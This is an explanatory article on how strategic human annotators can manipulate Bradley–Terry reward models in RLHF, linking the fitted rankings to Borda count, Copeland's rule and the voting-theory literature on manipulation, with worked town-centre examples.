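# How strategic annotators can manipulate Bradley–Terry reward models, and what makes honest labelling pay

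## How annotators' comparisons shape a language model, and why an annotator might lie

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model's behaviour using people's judgments of its responses. A developer shows these people, called annotators, two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to build a scoring function, then trains the language model to write responses that score well.

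An annotator's choice between two responses changes what the model later writes for everyone. Accounts of the method usually assume that she picks the response she thinks is better. But if she knows her choice has this effect and has views about how the model should behave, she may sometimes get closer to the model she wants by picking the response she likes less. Whether she can depends on how the developer turns labels into a model.

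### From one label to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides the usual procedure into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers to get a base model. They then collect annotators' comparisons of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score higher.

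OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is the standard early example. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. It then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

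Suppose that a user asks whether her town should close its centre to cars. Response *a* sets out the arguments on both sides. Response *b* argues for the closure. An annotator picks *a*, and the dataset gains one entry: the prompt, the winner, the loser. Write r(a) and r(b) for the reward model's scores. The Bradley–Terry model converts them into a probability that an annotator prefers *a*:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

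Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a logistic loss. For each label it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to that label:

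loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

If *a*'s score is one point higher than *b*'s, a label for *a* adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for *b* adds 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label changes the difference between the scores, and its size equals the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite label. This is 0.27 for a label for *a* and 0.73 for a label for *b*. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change them more, whether or not the labels are honest.

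Developers usually use pooled training, which fits one reward model to everyone's labels without using who gave them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the label but is never an input to the reward model. Suppose a hundred annotators compare *a* with *b*, 52 pick *a*, and there are no other data. The fitted reward model then predicts that *a* is preferred with probability 0.52, so it scores *a* above *b* by log(52/48), or about 0.08.

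That looks like a negligible lead. How much it matters depends on the last phase, in which developers look for a policy (the language model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) with a high average reward. They also penalise distance from the base model, since the reward model is only reliable on responses like those it was fitted to. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the policy π maximises

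average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, base)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities lie from the base model's. Setting the derivative for each response's probability to zero gives log(π/base) = β × reward + a constant. The best policy therefore has a closed form:

π(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

for a prompt x and a response y, with a constant of proportionality that makes the probabilities sum to one. Near β = 0 the policy stays at the base model. As β grows, probability moves towards the responses with the highest scores. (Rafailov and many others write β for the inverse of this quantity, so that in their papers a large β holds the policy close to the base model.)

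In the earlier example, 52 annotators out of a hundred chose *a* over *b*. If the base model wrote both equally often, the policy chooses *a* 52% of the time with β = 1 and 83% of the time with β = 20. If four annotators now switch from *a* to *b*, the figure at β = 20 falls to 17%. Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimisation can magnify errors that look minor when the reward model is fitted. It can magnify the effect of lies in the same way.

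Both the formula and the example are idealised. Real training only approximates the best policy, and a real reward model is a neural network that generalises, rather than a separate score fitted to each response. A label about town centres therefore also shifts the scores of even-handed answers to other questions, including ones the annotator never saw. Not all developers fit a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the closed form above to train the policy directly on the labels, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

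Developers no longer rely only on human comparisons at this stage of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how they have added labels written by other language models, prompt-specific checklists, and rewards for answers that a program can verify. He says most of the current innovation is in these verifiable rewards. Still, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the Bradley–Terry loss as the most common objective for reward models, and a program cannot verify answers to questions like the one about the town centre.

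### Borda count, by points and by wins

If *a* and *b* were the only responses that mattered, an annotator who always prefers *b* could do no better than to pick *b*, since every label for *a* makes *a* more likely. Lying can help when there is a third response, because the fitted scores then have to account for several comparisons at once. In the idealised case, the scores rank the responses by a voting rule called Borda count.

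Voting theorists usually state the Borda rule in points. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last, and the candidate with the most points wins. Researchers who study reward models tend to use an average instead, defining a response's Borda count as the fraction of comparisons it wins against the other candidates.

For a single ranking it is easy to see that these agree. Add a response *c*, which argues against closing the town centre, and take an annotator who ranks *b* first, *a* second and *c* third. The points are 2, 1 and 0. Response *b* wins both of its comparisons, *a* wins one of two, and *c* wins neither, so the shares are 1, 1/2 and 0, which is the points divided by two. Nothing changes with more annotators except the divisor. Let three annotators rank *b*, *a*, *c* and two rank *a*, *c*, *b*:

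| Response | Total points | Average share of wins against the other two | Same average, with a self-comparison that counts as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (both sides) | 7 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| *b* (for closure) | 6 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| *c* (against closure) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The points are ten times the shares. The last column uses the definition from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who average over all candidates, including the response itself. Including the response moves the numbers closer to one half but cannot change their order.

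Response *a* comes first in every column, although three of the five annotators prefer *b* to it, because two annotators rank *b* last and none ranks *a* last. A response's position therefore also depends on how annotators rank it against *c*, and an annotator can misreport that part of her ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known that Borda count gives voters a reason to misreport.

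### Four kinds of bad label

Honest annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better, so disagreement alone does not make a label bad. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators they hired agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and considered this quite high for such a complex task.

A *careless* label reflects no real preference. The annotator clicks through, or has no opinion but gives one because the form requires it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that a good deal of annotation is careless in this sense, especially on questions of value. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgment on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so collecting more data will not average it out.

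A *noisy* label reflects a preference imperfectly, because the annotator tries to pick the better response but misjudges. Bradley–Terry training allows for some of this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the reward model still orders responses by their average utility, under mild conditions on that distribution. Errors cause problems when they favour one sort of response. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions that an annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

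An annotator labels *strategically* when she knows what she prefers but reports something else because she expects the resulting model to suit her better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) gives the example of annotators who misreport to reinforce narratives favourable to their own views.

An *adversarial* label comes from someone who wants to do damage. Researchers studying such labels typically assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the data and examine how much harm she can do, which doesn't require a theory of her preferences. Rewarding honest labelling doesn't defend against this attacker, because if she wants a harmful model, her honest ranking already puts the most harmful response first.

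What follows is mainly about strategic labels, since a better rule could in principle remove the reason for them. The other kinds still matter because they reach the reward model in the same form, and a developer can rarely tell from a label which kind it is. An annotator who picks *c* over *a* may be lying, tired or sincere. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the two usual checks: comparing an annotator's labels with "gold" labels written by the designers, and measuring how far annotators agree. Both can expose carelessness. But a strategic annotator can pass the gold-label check by answering honestly wherever she suspects that the designers have settled the answer, and lying only on contested questions. The agreement check counts against honest annotators with minority views as much as against liars.

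### What it means for honesty to be the best policy

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with rules for self-interested participants, has a precise term for a rule that leaves nobody a reason to lie. A training procedure is *strategyproof* if no annotator can get an outcome she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, let f be the procedure that turns everyone's labels into a policy, and let Uᵢ be annotator i's true utility from a policy. Write Tᵢ for her truthful labels, Lᵢ for labels under some misreport, and R for everything the others submit. Then f is strategyproof if, for every i, every misreport and every R,

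E[Uᵢ(f(Tᵢ, R))] ≥ E[Uᵢ(f(Lᵢ, R))]

where E is the average over the randomness in her labels and in the procedure. It is *approximately* strategyproof, with a tolerance ε, if

E[Uᵢ(f(Tᵢ, R))] ≥ E[Uᵢ(f(Lᵢ, R))] − ε

so that lying never gains her more than ε. This number is in the units of her utility, and one cannot say whether 0.01 is small without knowing how much she has at stake.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that an honest annotator has a true reward function and labels each pair at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that follow from it. She misreports when she labels as if she had a different reward function. This includes exaggerating a real preference. If her honest labels would favour *b* over *a* six times in ten and she picks *b* every time, she has misreported, although she does prefer *b*. The researchers deliberately exclude the flipping of individual labels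 after they are drawn, because an annotator who does that might only be correcting her own noise.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality for a simpler case, in which each person reports her whole preference at once and nothing has to be estimated from noisy labels. It adds a second requirement, unanimity: if everybody has the same preferences, the procedure must choose what is best by those preferences. Some such requirement is necessary because strategyproofness by itself is easy to achieve. A developer who ignores every label and ships the base model has a strategyproof procedure. The hard part is to combine strategyproofness with high *social welfare*, the average of all annotators' true utilities from the policy.

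### Who would bother

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators, users and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) as a kind of electorate whose members may each have an incentive to steer the result. That incentive must be much stronger in some groups than in others.

Contracted workers are the familiar kind of annotator. If a team of 40 splits the work evenly, each person supplies a fortieth of the labels, which is far more influence than a voter has in a public election. But most of them presumably take the work for the money, and developers usually instruct them to apply the developers' criteria instead of their own. Coyne calls this the "extension" model of annotation, since the annotator extends the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for.

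In Coyne's other two models, annotators have more reason to care about the result. A developer may consult people as *evidence*, such as medical experts on medical answers, or may give a representative panel *authority* over how the system behaves. Coyne compares such a panel to a small legislature. Its members are there because they hold views, and legislators vote tactically. He also suggests that questions to a panel with authority might mention how the developer will use the answers. That may be right on grounds of legitimacy, but it also gives a strategic annotator the information she needs to manipulate the result.

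Users have a stake in how a model is trained because they will use it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose developer asks customers which responses help them. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grants less. A low-income student who understood the process would have good reason to exaggerate her preference for responses that mention them. This example and the one about favourable narratives are both hypothetical and aren't evidence that annotators lie, but they show that the motive for lying need not be disreputable.

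Organised groups may have the strongest motive to lie, along with the means to coordinate. Lambert mentions that Anthropic has experimented with letting outside groups write principles for its models and then training the models on those principles. Writing principles differs from labelling pairs of responses, but a political party, church or trade association that took part could, like a single annotator, have to choose between stating its view accurately and overstating it to get the model it wants.

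All these people care what the model does, but a worker who cares only about pay has a different reason to misreport. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), each worker wants a high weight in the platform's aggregation. Under one standard way of estimating the weights, she does better by siding with the expected majority than by reporting what she believes. Paying for agreement would give her more reason to conform. It would deter an annotator who lies to shift the consensus and change the model only if that annotator valued the money more than the change.

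## Why a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count

The Bradley–Terry loss fits scores to labels, and its connection to Borda count comes from the condition that the best-fitting scores must meet. Siththaranjan and colleagues state this connection as their Theorem 3.1. Suppose one prompt has a finite set of candidate responses, annotators compare every pair equally often, and the number of labels grows without limit. If the developer then chooses whatever scores minimise the loss, response *a* scores higher than response *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count.

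The theorem uses only the share of labels that each response gets in each pair. It assumes nothing about how annotators choose, so it holds even if they depart from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, disagree with one another or label dishonestly.

### From the loss to the ranking

Write p(a, c) for the share of labels that favour *a* over *c*. The average loss on that pair is

−p(a, c) log σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(c, a) log σ(r(c) − r(a))

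and the total loss is the sum over all pairs. To find its minimum, raise r(a) a little and leave the other scores alone. The loss on pairs without *a* stays the same. On the pair of *a* and *c* it changes at the rate

σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)

which is the share of wins that the reward model predicts for *a*, minus the share that *a* actually gets. At the minimum these differences must add up to zero, or the developer could lower the loss by moving r(a). So for every response *a*, summing over all the other responses *c*,

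Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

Predicted wins equal observed wins. The right-hand side is the Borda count of *a*, apart from the division by the number of opponents.

This doesn't yet settle the order, because *a* and *b* have slightly different opponents: *a* faces *b*, and *b* faces *a*. Halpern and colleagues solve this by also comparing each response with itself, which adds half a win to both sides. The left-hand side is then F(r(a)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses *c*, so F is the same function for every response. Each term increases with t, so F does too. The response with more observed wins therefore has the higher score.

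The five annotators who ranked the town-centre responses show how this works. Three ranked them *b*, *a*, *c* and two ranked them *a*, *c*, *b*. Solving the equations puts *a* 0.31 points above *b*, and *b* 1.24 points above *c*:

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| *a* over *c* | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| *b* over *c* | 0.60 | 0.78 |

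Every prediction is wrong, and the first is on the wrong side of one half, but each response has the same total number of wins in both columns: 1.40 for *a*, 1.20 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of rankings, with colours as the candidates, and calls the result counterintuitive because a majority prefers the runner-up to the winner.

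The scores preserve only the order of the Borda counts. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes training as raising each response's probability in proportion to its Borda count, which is too strong. The Borda count of *a* is 1.17 times that of *b*, but training multiplies the probability of *a* relative to *b* by 1.36 with β = 1 and by about 450 with β = 20. The chapter also lists a correct Bradley–Terry model as a condition for the result, but the derivation doesn't use this condition. The ranking follows Borda count even though no set of scores could produce the shares in the table.

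The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that the higher a response's Borda count, the more this method increases its probability relative to the base model. A response with a high Borda count may still be rare after training if the base model almost never wrote it.

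### When annotators are unanimous

Sometimes no scores minimise the loss. Suppose there are only two responses and every annotator prefers *a*. A larger lead for *a* always lowers the loss, so no finite lead is best. With more responses, the same happens whenever they can be split into two groups so that every annotator prefers everything in one group to everything in the other. One unanimous pair is then not enough to cause the problem. All five annotators prefer *a* to *c*, but the scores stay finite because some prefer *c* to *b* and some prefer *b* to *a*.

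Siththaranjan and colleagues handle this by adding a penalty to the loss, λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The penalised loss always has exactly one minimum, and at that minimum

λ r(a) + predicted wins of *a* = observed wins of *a*

The left-hand side still increases with r(a), so the last step of the derivation still holds and the order is still the Borda order. The penalty only pulls the scores towards zero. With two responses and unanimous annotators, λ = 0.1 limits *a*'s lead to 2.13 points, at which the reward model predicts that *a* wins 89% of the time.

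### From tournaments to annotators

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets predicted wins equal to observed wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels (1969) and Thomas Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption, every player has a true strength, and ranking players by their wins recovers the order of those strengths.

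Lowell Anderson and colleagues compared Zermelo's method with Borda voting in 2009 and came closest to the modern statement of the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who also acknowledge similar results by Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal from 2014, applied it to people who want different things. When the shares average over annotators with conflicting preferences, there may be no true strength to recover, and fitting the model becomes a way to settle their disagreement.

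### Which responses annotators see

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair comes up equally often. Halpern and colleagues' survey gives a more general version, in which the developer draws both responses independently from one distribution, such as the base model's. The scores then follow a weighted Borda count, in which comparisons with frequently drawn responses count for more.

The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developer samples as well as on what annotators think. In the town-centre example, *a* comes first because it never loses to *c*, which makes up a third of the sample. If *c*'s share falls below a fifth, with *a* and *b* equally common, *b* overtakes *a* without any annotator changing her mind.

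Shirali and colleagues construct a closer case, with two equally common types of annotator and three responses. Annotators prefer the first response to the second 49.8% of the time, but the first does better against the third. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% moves the first ahead of the second. The ranking would depend on the sampling even with infinite data. They found the same sensitivity when they modelled the answers of 5,101 people to a Pew Research Center question about buying an electric car. When the four possible answers were sampled equally, Borda count put first an answer that was only the second or third choice of each political group. Changing the sampling put a different answer first.

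Near-duplicates can also shift the ranking, because language models tend to write many paraphrases of the same answer and each paraphrase counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide which responses count as similar.

If the developer selects particular pairs instead of drawing both responses independently, the reward model may not rank responses by Borda count. The fit then matches predicted to observed wins only on the pairs she selected, and different responses face different opponents. Suppose nobody compares *a* with *c*. The scores then reproduce the other two shares exactly, which puts *b* first and leaves *a* and *c* tied, although every annotator prefers *a* to *c*. A response that faced strong opponents can also score above one that won more often against weak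 ones. Adjusting for opponents' strength is sensible in a tournament where players don't all meet, but the resulting order is not Borda count. OpenAI's practice of splitting each ranking into all its pairs avoids the problem within a prompt. Other pipelines may not avoid it. The Stanford chapter warns that they may oversample long or controversial responses, and that different pools of annotators may label different pairs.

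### Finite data and shared parameters

Unlimited data is the least important of the theorem's conditions. If every pair has the same number of labels, the derivation works for any finite number of them, and the scores rank responses by recorded wins. Those wins are a noisy estimate of what the whole population prefers.

Real datasets are much sparser than this. If only one annotator ranks the responses to a prompt, the Borda order for that prompt is her ranking. Any averaging over annotators then happens across prompts, as the network generalises from one to another. The theorem doesn't cover that step, because it assumes each response's score can be set independently.

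If a response's score is instead a weighted sum of known features and the developer can adjust only the weights, repeating the derivation for one weight gives a looser condition. Each response's predicted wins minus its observed wins, multiplied by its value of that feature, must sum to zero over all responses, so errors on individual responses can cancel out.

A reward model that scores responses by their features can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers, which Borda count never does. Suppose length is the only feature, and three responses have 100, 200 and 1,000 words. Every annotator likes the 1,000-word response best and the 200-word response least. The best fit gives length a positive weight, because that gets both comparisons with the longest response right by wide margins. The reward model therefore scores the 200-word response above the 100-word one.

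*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models whose scores are linear in the features. It proves that for a broad class of losses that includes Bradley–Terry, there are features and annotators for which the fitted model reverses a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues note that later work extended this result to richer reward models. These proofs don't show that reversals are common in large networks, only that they are possible.

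### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Some developers collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems do this deliberately, treating the minority labels as noise. Each share p(a, c) then becomes 1 or 0, and a response's observed wins become the number of majority contests it wins. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so the model ranks responses by that number, which is Copeland's rule. The penalty is needed more often, because every comparison now looks unanimous.

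In the town-centre example, majority labels move *b* up to first place, because it beats both *a* and *c* by three annotators to two. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) proposes majority labels because they always rank first a response that beats every other by majority, a property called Condorcet consistency. *Differential Voting* (2026) changes the loss instead of the labels, and its "soft Copeland" loss has the same property in the limit. The drawback is that margins disappear, so the unanimous preference for *a* over *c* counts no more than a three-to-two split.

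*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that ordinary training is also Condorcet consistent when a single annotator labels each comparison. This offers little reassurance, because a lone label is automatically the majority of the labels collected, even if most of the group would disagree with it. An annotator drawn at random from the five would pick *a* over *b* two times in five, although the majority of the group prefers *b*.

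Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among voting rules that award points by rank, Borda count is essentially the only one a developer can compute from pairwise shares alone. She cannot tell which response most annotators rank first, for instance, because groups of annotators with different first choices can produce identical shares.

### A simulation with a hidden coin flip

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem on synthetic data. Each response is a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden coin flip represents information the reward model isn't given, such as the annotator's identity. Below 0.8, a response's utility is the number itself, regardless of the flip. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is twice the number on heads and zero on tails. Expected utility therefore always equals the number, so the best response is 1.

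Borda count ranks the responses differently. A response just under 0.8 beats almost everything below 0.8, and on tails it also beats everything above, so its Borda count is about 0.90. The response at 1 wins on heads but loses to everything below 0.8 on tails, so its Borda count is 0.55, the same as for the response at 0.45. The learned scores agreed closely with Borda count and diverged from expected utility, so a policy trained on them would favour responses just below 0.8.

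The same researchers prove that no method can recover expected utility from comparisons in every case. Suppose that in one group of annotators, half gain 3 units of utility from switching from response A to response B, and half lose 1. In a second group, half gain 1 and half lose 3. The labels split evenly in both groups, although the switch raises average utility in the first and lowers it in the second.

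The simulation comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions, so its success is weak evidence about large reward models. The researchers also trained reward models based on a seven-billion-parameter language model, using a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the mixed reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on harmlessness labels alone. The researchers suggest that Borda-style averaging explains this, but they did not compare the scores with Borda counts.

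### What the theorem implies about lying

In their abstract, Siththaranjan and colleagues call the incentive to misreport a key implication of the theorem. They argue that reward models that rank responses by Borda count inherit its known weakness to misreporting, and they cite a 1998 article by Michael Dummett for that weakness. The paper contains no separate theorem about annotators' incentives, and none of its experiments includes an annotator, real or simulated, who misreports to get a better result.

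The inference is reasonable where the theorem's conditions hold, but an annotator's position differs from a voter's. An annotator may see only one or two pairs, whereas a voter submits a whole ranking. A policy also spreads probability over many responses instead of choosing one winner, so swapping two close scores might hardly change what the model writes unless β is large. Whether lying benefits the annotator also depends on what they know about everyone else's labels.

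The theorem explains why an annotator with strong feelings might be tempted to misreport her ranking. Borda count replaces her utility for each response with the share of responses that she ranks below it. So if two students rank the responses in the same order, one who desperately needs to hear about Pell Grants has no more influence than one who mildly prefers to. To give one preference more weight, an annotator has to change where she ranks another response.

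## How one annotator can change the top-ranked response

Borda count includes comparisons with responses that have no chance of coming first. An annotator can therefore hurt her favourite's main rival by falsely reporting that the rival loses to them. In a small pool, this can take very few labels.

### Two labels out of thirty

Suppose five annotators rank four responses to the question about closing the town centre to cars. Response A sets out both sides, B argues for the closure, C is vague and D is off topic. Three rank them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, A beats B by 13 points to 12.

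Now one of B's two supporters reports B, C, D, A. She still puts B first, but she moves A from second place to last, and B wins:

| Response | Points if everyone is honest | Points after the misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A (both sides) | 13 | 11 |
| B (for closure) | 12 | 12 |
| C (vague) | 5 | 6 |
| D (off the subject) | 0 | 1 |

If the annotators label pairs instead, each labels six, so the developer has 30 labels. The misreporting annotator flips two of hers by picking C over A and D over A. Her other four labels are honest, including B over A. Flipping only one label would have produced a tie at 12.

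The Bradley–Terry scores change in the same direction. With honest labels and a very small penalty on the scores, A scores about 0.41 points above B. After the misreport, B scores 0.30 points above A. The reward model then predicts that an annotator prefers B to A 57% of the time, although three of the five labels on that pair still favour A.

The annotator's gain from lying depends on β, which sets how strongly the developer optimises for reward. Suppose the base model writes the four responses equally often. With β = 20, the trained model almost always writes A if she is honest and almost always writes B if she lies. With β = 1, it writes A 60% of the time and B 40% if she is honest, but A 38%, B 52%, C 9% and D 1% if she lies. If B is worth 1 to her and C and D are worth nothing, then at β = 1 she gains by lying only when A is worth less than about 0.53.

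### Burying a rival

Voting theorists call this move *burying*. A voter buries a candidate when she ranks it below others that she actually likes less.

Each flipped label shifts the gap between A and B by a point, even though neither label compares A with B. Under Borda count, a win over C is worth as much to A as a win over B, so when the annotator picks C over A, A loses a win and B keeps all of its wins. Similarly, a sports team that sometimes loses to weak opponents can be rated below a team that always beats them, even if the first team usually wins when the two meet.

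Reversing her label on A and B would move the gap by two points, but she already picks B, so lying about that pair wouldn't help her. She can instead bury A by labelling it worse than the other responses. If she honestly ranks B first and A second, her labels give B a lead of one point over A. If she keeps B first but puts A last among m responses, they give B a lead of m − 1 points, which is three here and would be nine with ten responses.

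An annotator who knows everyone else's ranking can easily find such a lie. Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, prove that a simple procedure always finds a winning misreport under Borda count if one exists. The voter puts her favourite first, then fills each lower place with any candidate that would still finish behind her favourite. In the example, the other four annotators give A 11 points, B 9, C 4 and D none. The remaining annotator puts B first, which brings it to 12. A can't go second, because that would bring it to 13, so C goes there. A can't go third either, because it would tie with B, so D goes third and A goes last.

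A voter can also gain under Borda count by lying in a different way. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, describes a voter whose favourite can't win and who ranks her second choice first to keep out the candidate she likes least. An annotator who prefers B to A would do this by picking A over B, to help A beat C, her least favourite, because she thinks only A or C can win.

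A's supporters can lie too. If one of them buries B in reply, B drops to 10 points and A wins again with 11. If all five annotators bury their rival, C gets 10 points, A 9, B 6 and D 5. The reward model then ranks C, the vague answer, first, although every annotator would honestly rank it third.

### How labelling differs from voting

*On the Computational Hardness of Manipulating Pairwise Voting Rules* (Vaish, Misra and colleagues, 2016) studies a setting close to the annotator's, a version of Borda count in which voters submit pairwise choices, sometimes for only some of the pairs.

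An annotator's labels don't have to form a ranking. She could pick her favourite, B, over A, but also pick A over C, C over D, and D over A, which a ranked ballot wouldn't allow. This helps her when several rivals are close behind B. Any ranking of three rivals gives one of them two wins against the others, while labels that go round in a circle give each rival one. If B would stay on top when each rival gets one win but not when any rival gets two, only the circle works. A developer who screens out inconsistent annotators might catch the circle, but the same screen would pass a consistent ranking such as B, C, D, A.

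Vaish and colleagues also prove that, with at least three candidates and two voters, every pairwise rule that gives each candidate some chance of winning can be manipulated. Their proof, however, starts from voters whose true preferences form a cycle, so it is less informative about annotators who have a consistent ranking but submit inconsistent labels.

An annotator's influence is limited because she usually sees only a few pairs for each prompt. B's supporter needs both of her false labels to make B win, so if the developer shows her only A and C, she can achieve at most a tie. Vaish and colleagues give a similar example, in which a fourth voter wants to defeat the current leader. She succeeds if she can compare her favourite with both other candidates, but fails if she can compare it only with the weaker of the two.

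Sparse labelling also helps her, because each label carries more weight when few people label the same pair. If one of three labels favours A over C, a fourth label against A lowers A's share from 1/3 to 1/4. After several hundred labels, one more would hardly change the share. If she is the only person to label a prompt, her only reason to lie would be to change the scores of similar responses elsewhere.

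Her biggest difficulty is that she has to guess which responses are close to ranking first. A voter can see the candidates on the ballot and use polls to judge who is ahead. An annotator comparing A and C doesn't see B, the response she prefers, and may not know that the model could write it. To help B by choosing C over A, she has to work out that A could outrank B and that C couldn't. If she is wrong about C, she may help to put it first.

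An annotator may still have some information about what the others prefer. In *Strategic voting and the Borda method*, Ludwin (1978) expected campaign managers to study opinion polls and tell their supporters how to vote. An annotator might use a public version of the model as a rough poll by asking it the same question many times and seeing which answers it tends to give. Those answers reflect earlier training, though, and may not match what the current annotators prefer.

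She also gets many attempts, so if she wants the model to give one-sided answers, she can mark down balanced ones on hundreds of prompts without correctly identifying the leading responses on each. For an annotator who acts alone and sees only a handful of random pairs, the lack of information probably still matters more than the freedom to be inconsistent. Several annotators who pool what they have seen would be in a better position.

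### How exposed Borda count is

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost any rule that picks one winner from rankings gives somebody a reason to lie in some election, so researchers compare how vulnerable different rules are to manipulation. In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski list several measures, including the probability that manipulation is possible, the kinds of preferences that allow it, and the difficulty of finding a successful lie.

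Borda count does poorly when voting rules are compared by the probability that an election can be manipulated. Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002), in *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, worked out which three-candidate elections a single voter or a coalition can manipulate. Their results suggest that Borda count is "significantly more vulnerable" than Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win.

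The five-annotator example shows one reason. Under Copeland's rule, A's win over C counts the same whether the annotators are unanimous or split four to one. After the misreport, A still beats B three to two and each of the other two responses four to one, so it still comes first. Vaish and colleagues point out that one voter can't change a majority contest that the others decide by more than one vote. A developer who kept only the majority label for each pair would have prevented this lie from changing the top response. Comparisons of this kind count the elections in which a lie could succeed, but they don't measure how often voters know enough to tell such a lie, or choose to.

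Restricting the preferences annotators may hold doesn't offer much protection either. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* looks for sets of rankings on which nobody can gain by lying, however the rule breaks ties. Among sufficiently varied sets, only those made up of a single ranking and its rotations qualify. With four responses, every annotator would have to hold one of the rankings A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; C, D, A, B; or D, A, B, C. A real pool of annotators is unlikely to meet this condition. Letting tied responses win together also doesn't help. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences* (2025) proves a manipulability result for a class of points-based rules that can return several winners, if voters can anticipate the outcome.

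A single voter who submits a ranking can work out how to lie using the procedure in Singh and de Raaij's notes, although some computer scientists have hoped that this calculation would be too hard. Vaish and colleagues find that the problem becomes NP-complete when a voter may skip pairs or contradict herself, even with only twelve other voters. This means that no known method solves every case quickly. If labels that follow some ranking would work, a simple procedure still finds them, so the hard cases are those in which she has to skip pairs or contradict herself. These cases hardly matter to an annotator who sees three pairs, since there are only eight ways to label them.

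Coalitions also face a hard problem, because their members must divide the points they give away so that no rival collects too many. In 2011, computer scientists proved that this is NP-hard under Borda count, even for two coordinated voters. But simple greedy methods had already found the best manipulation in the vast majority of randomly generated elections. Singh and de Raaij warn against relying on hardness because it describes the worst case, and almost every election in practice might be easy.

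### The size of the electorate

A single voter has less influence as the electorate grows. Ludwin thought strategic voting was most likely in small bodies such as committees, and noted that the correct strategy becomes less clear with more voters and candidates.

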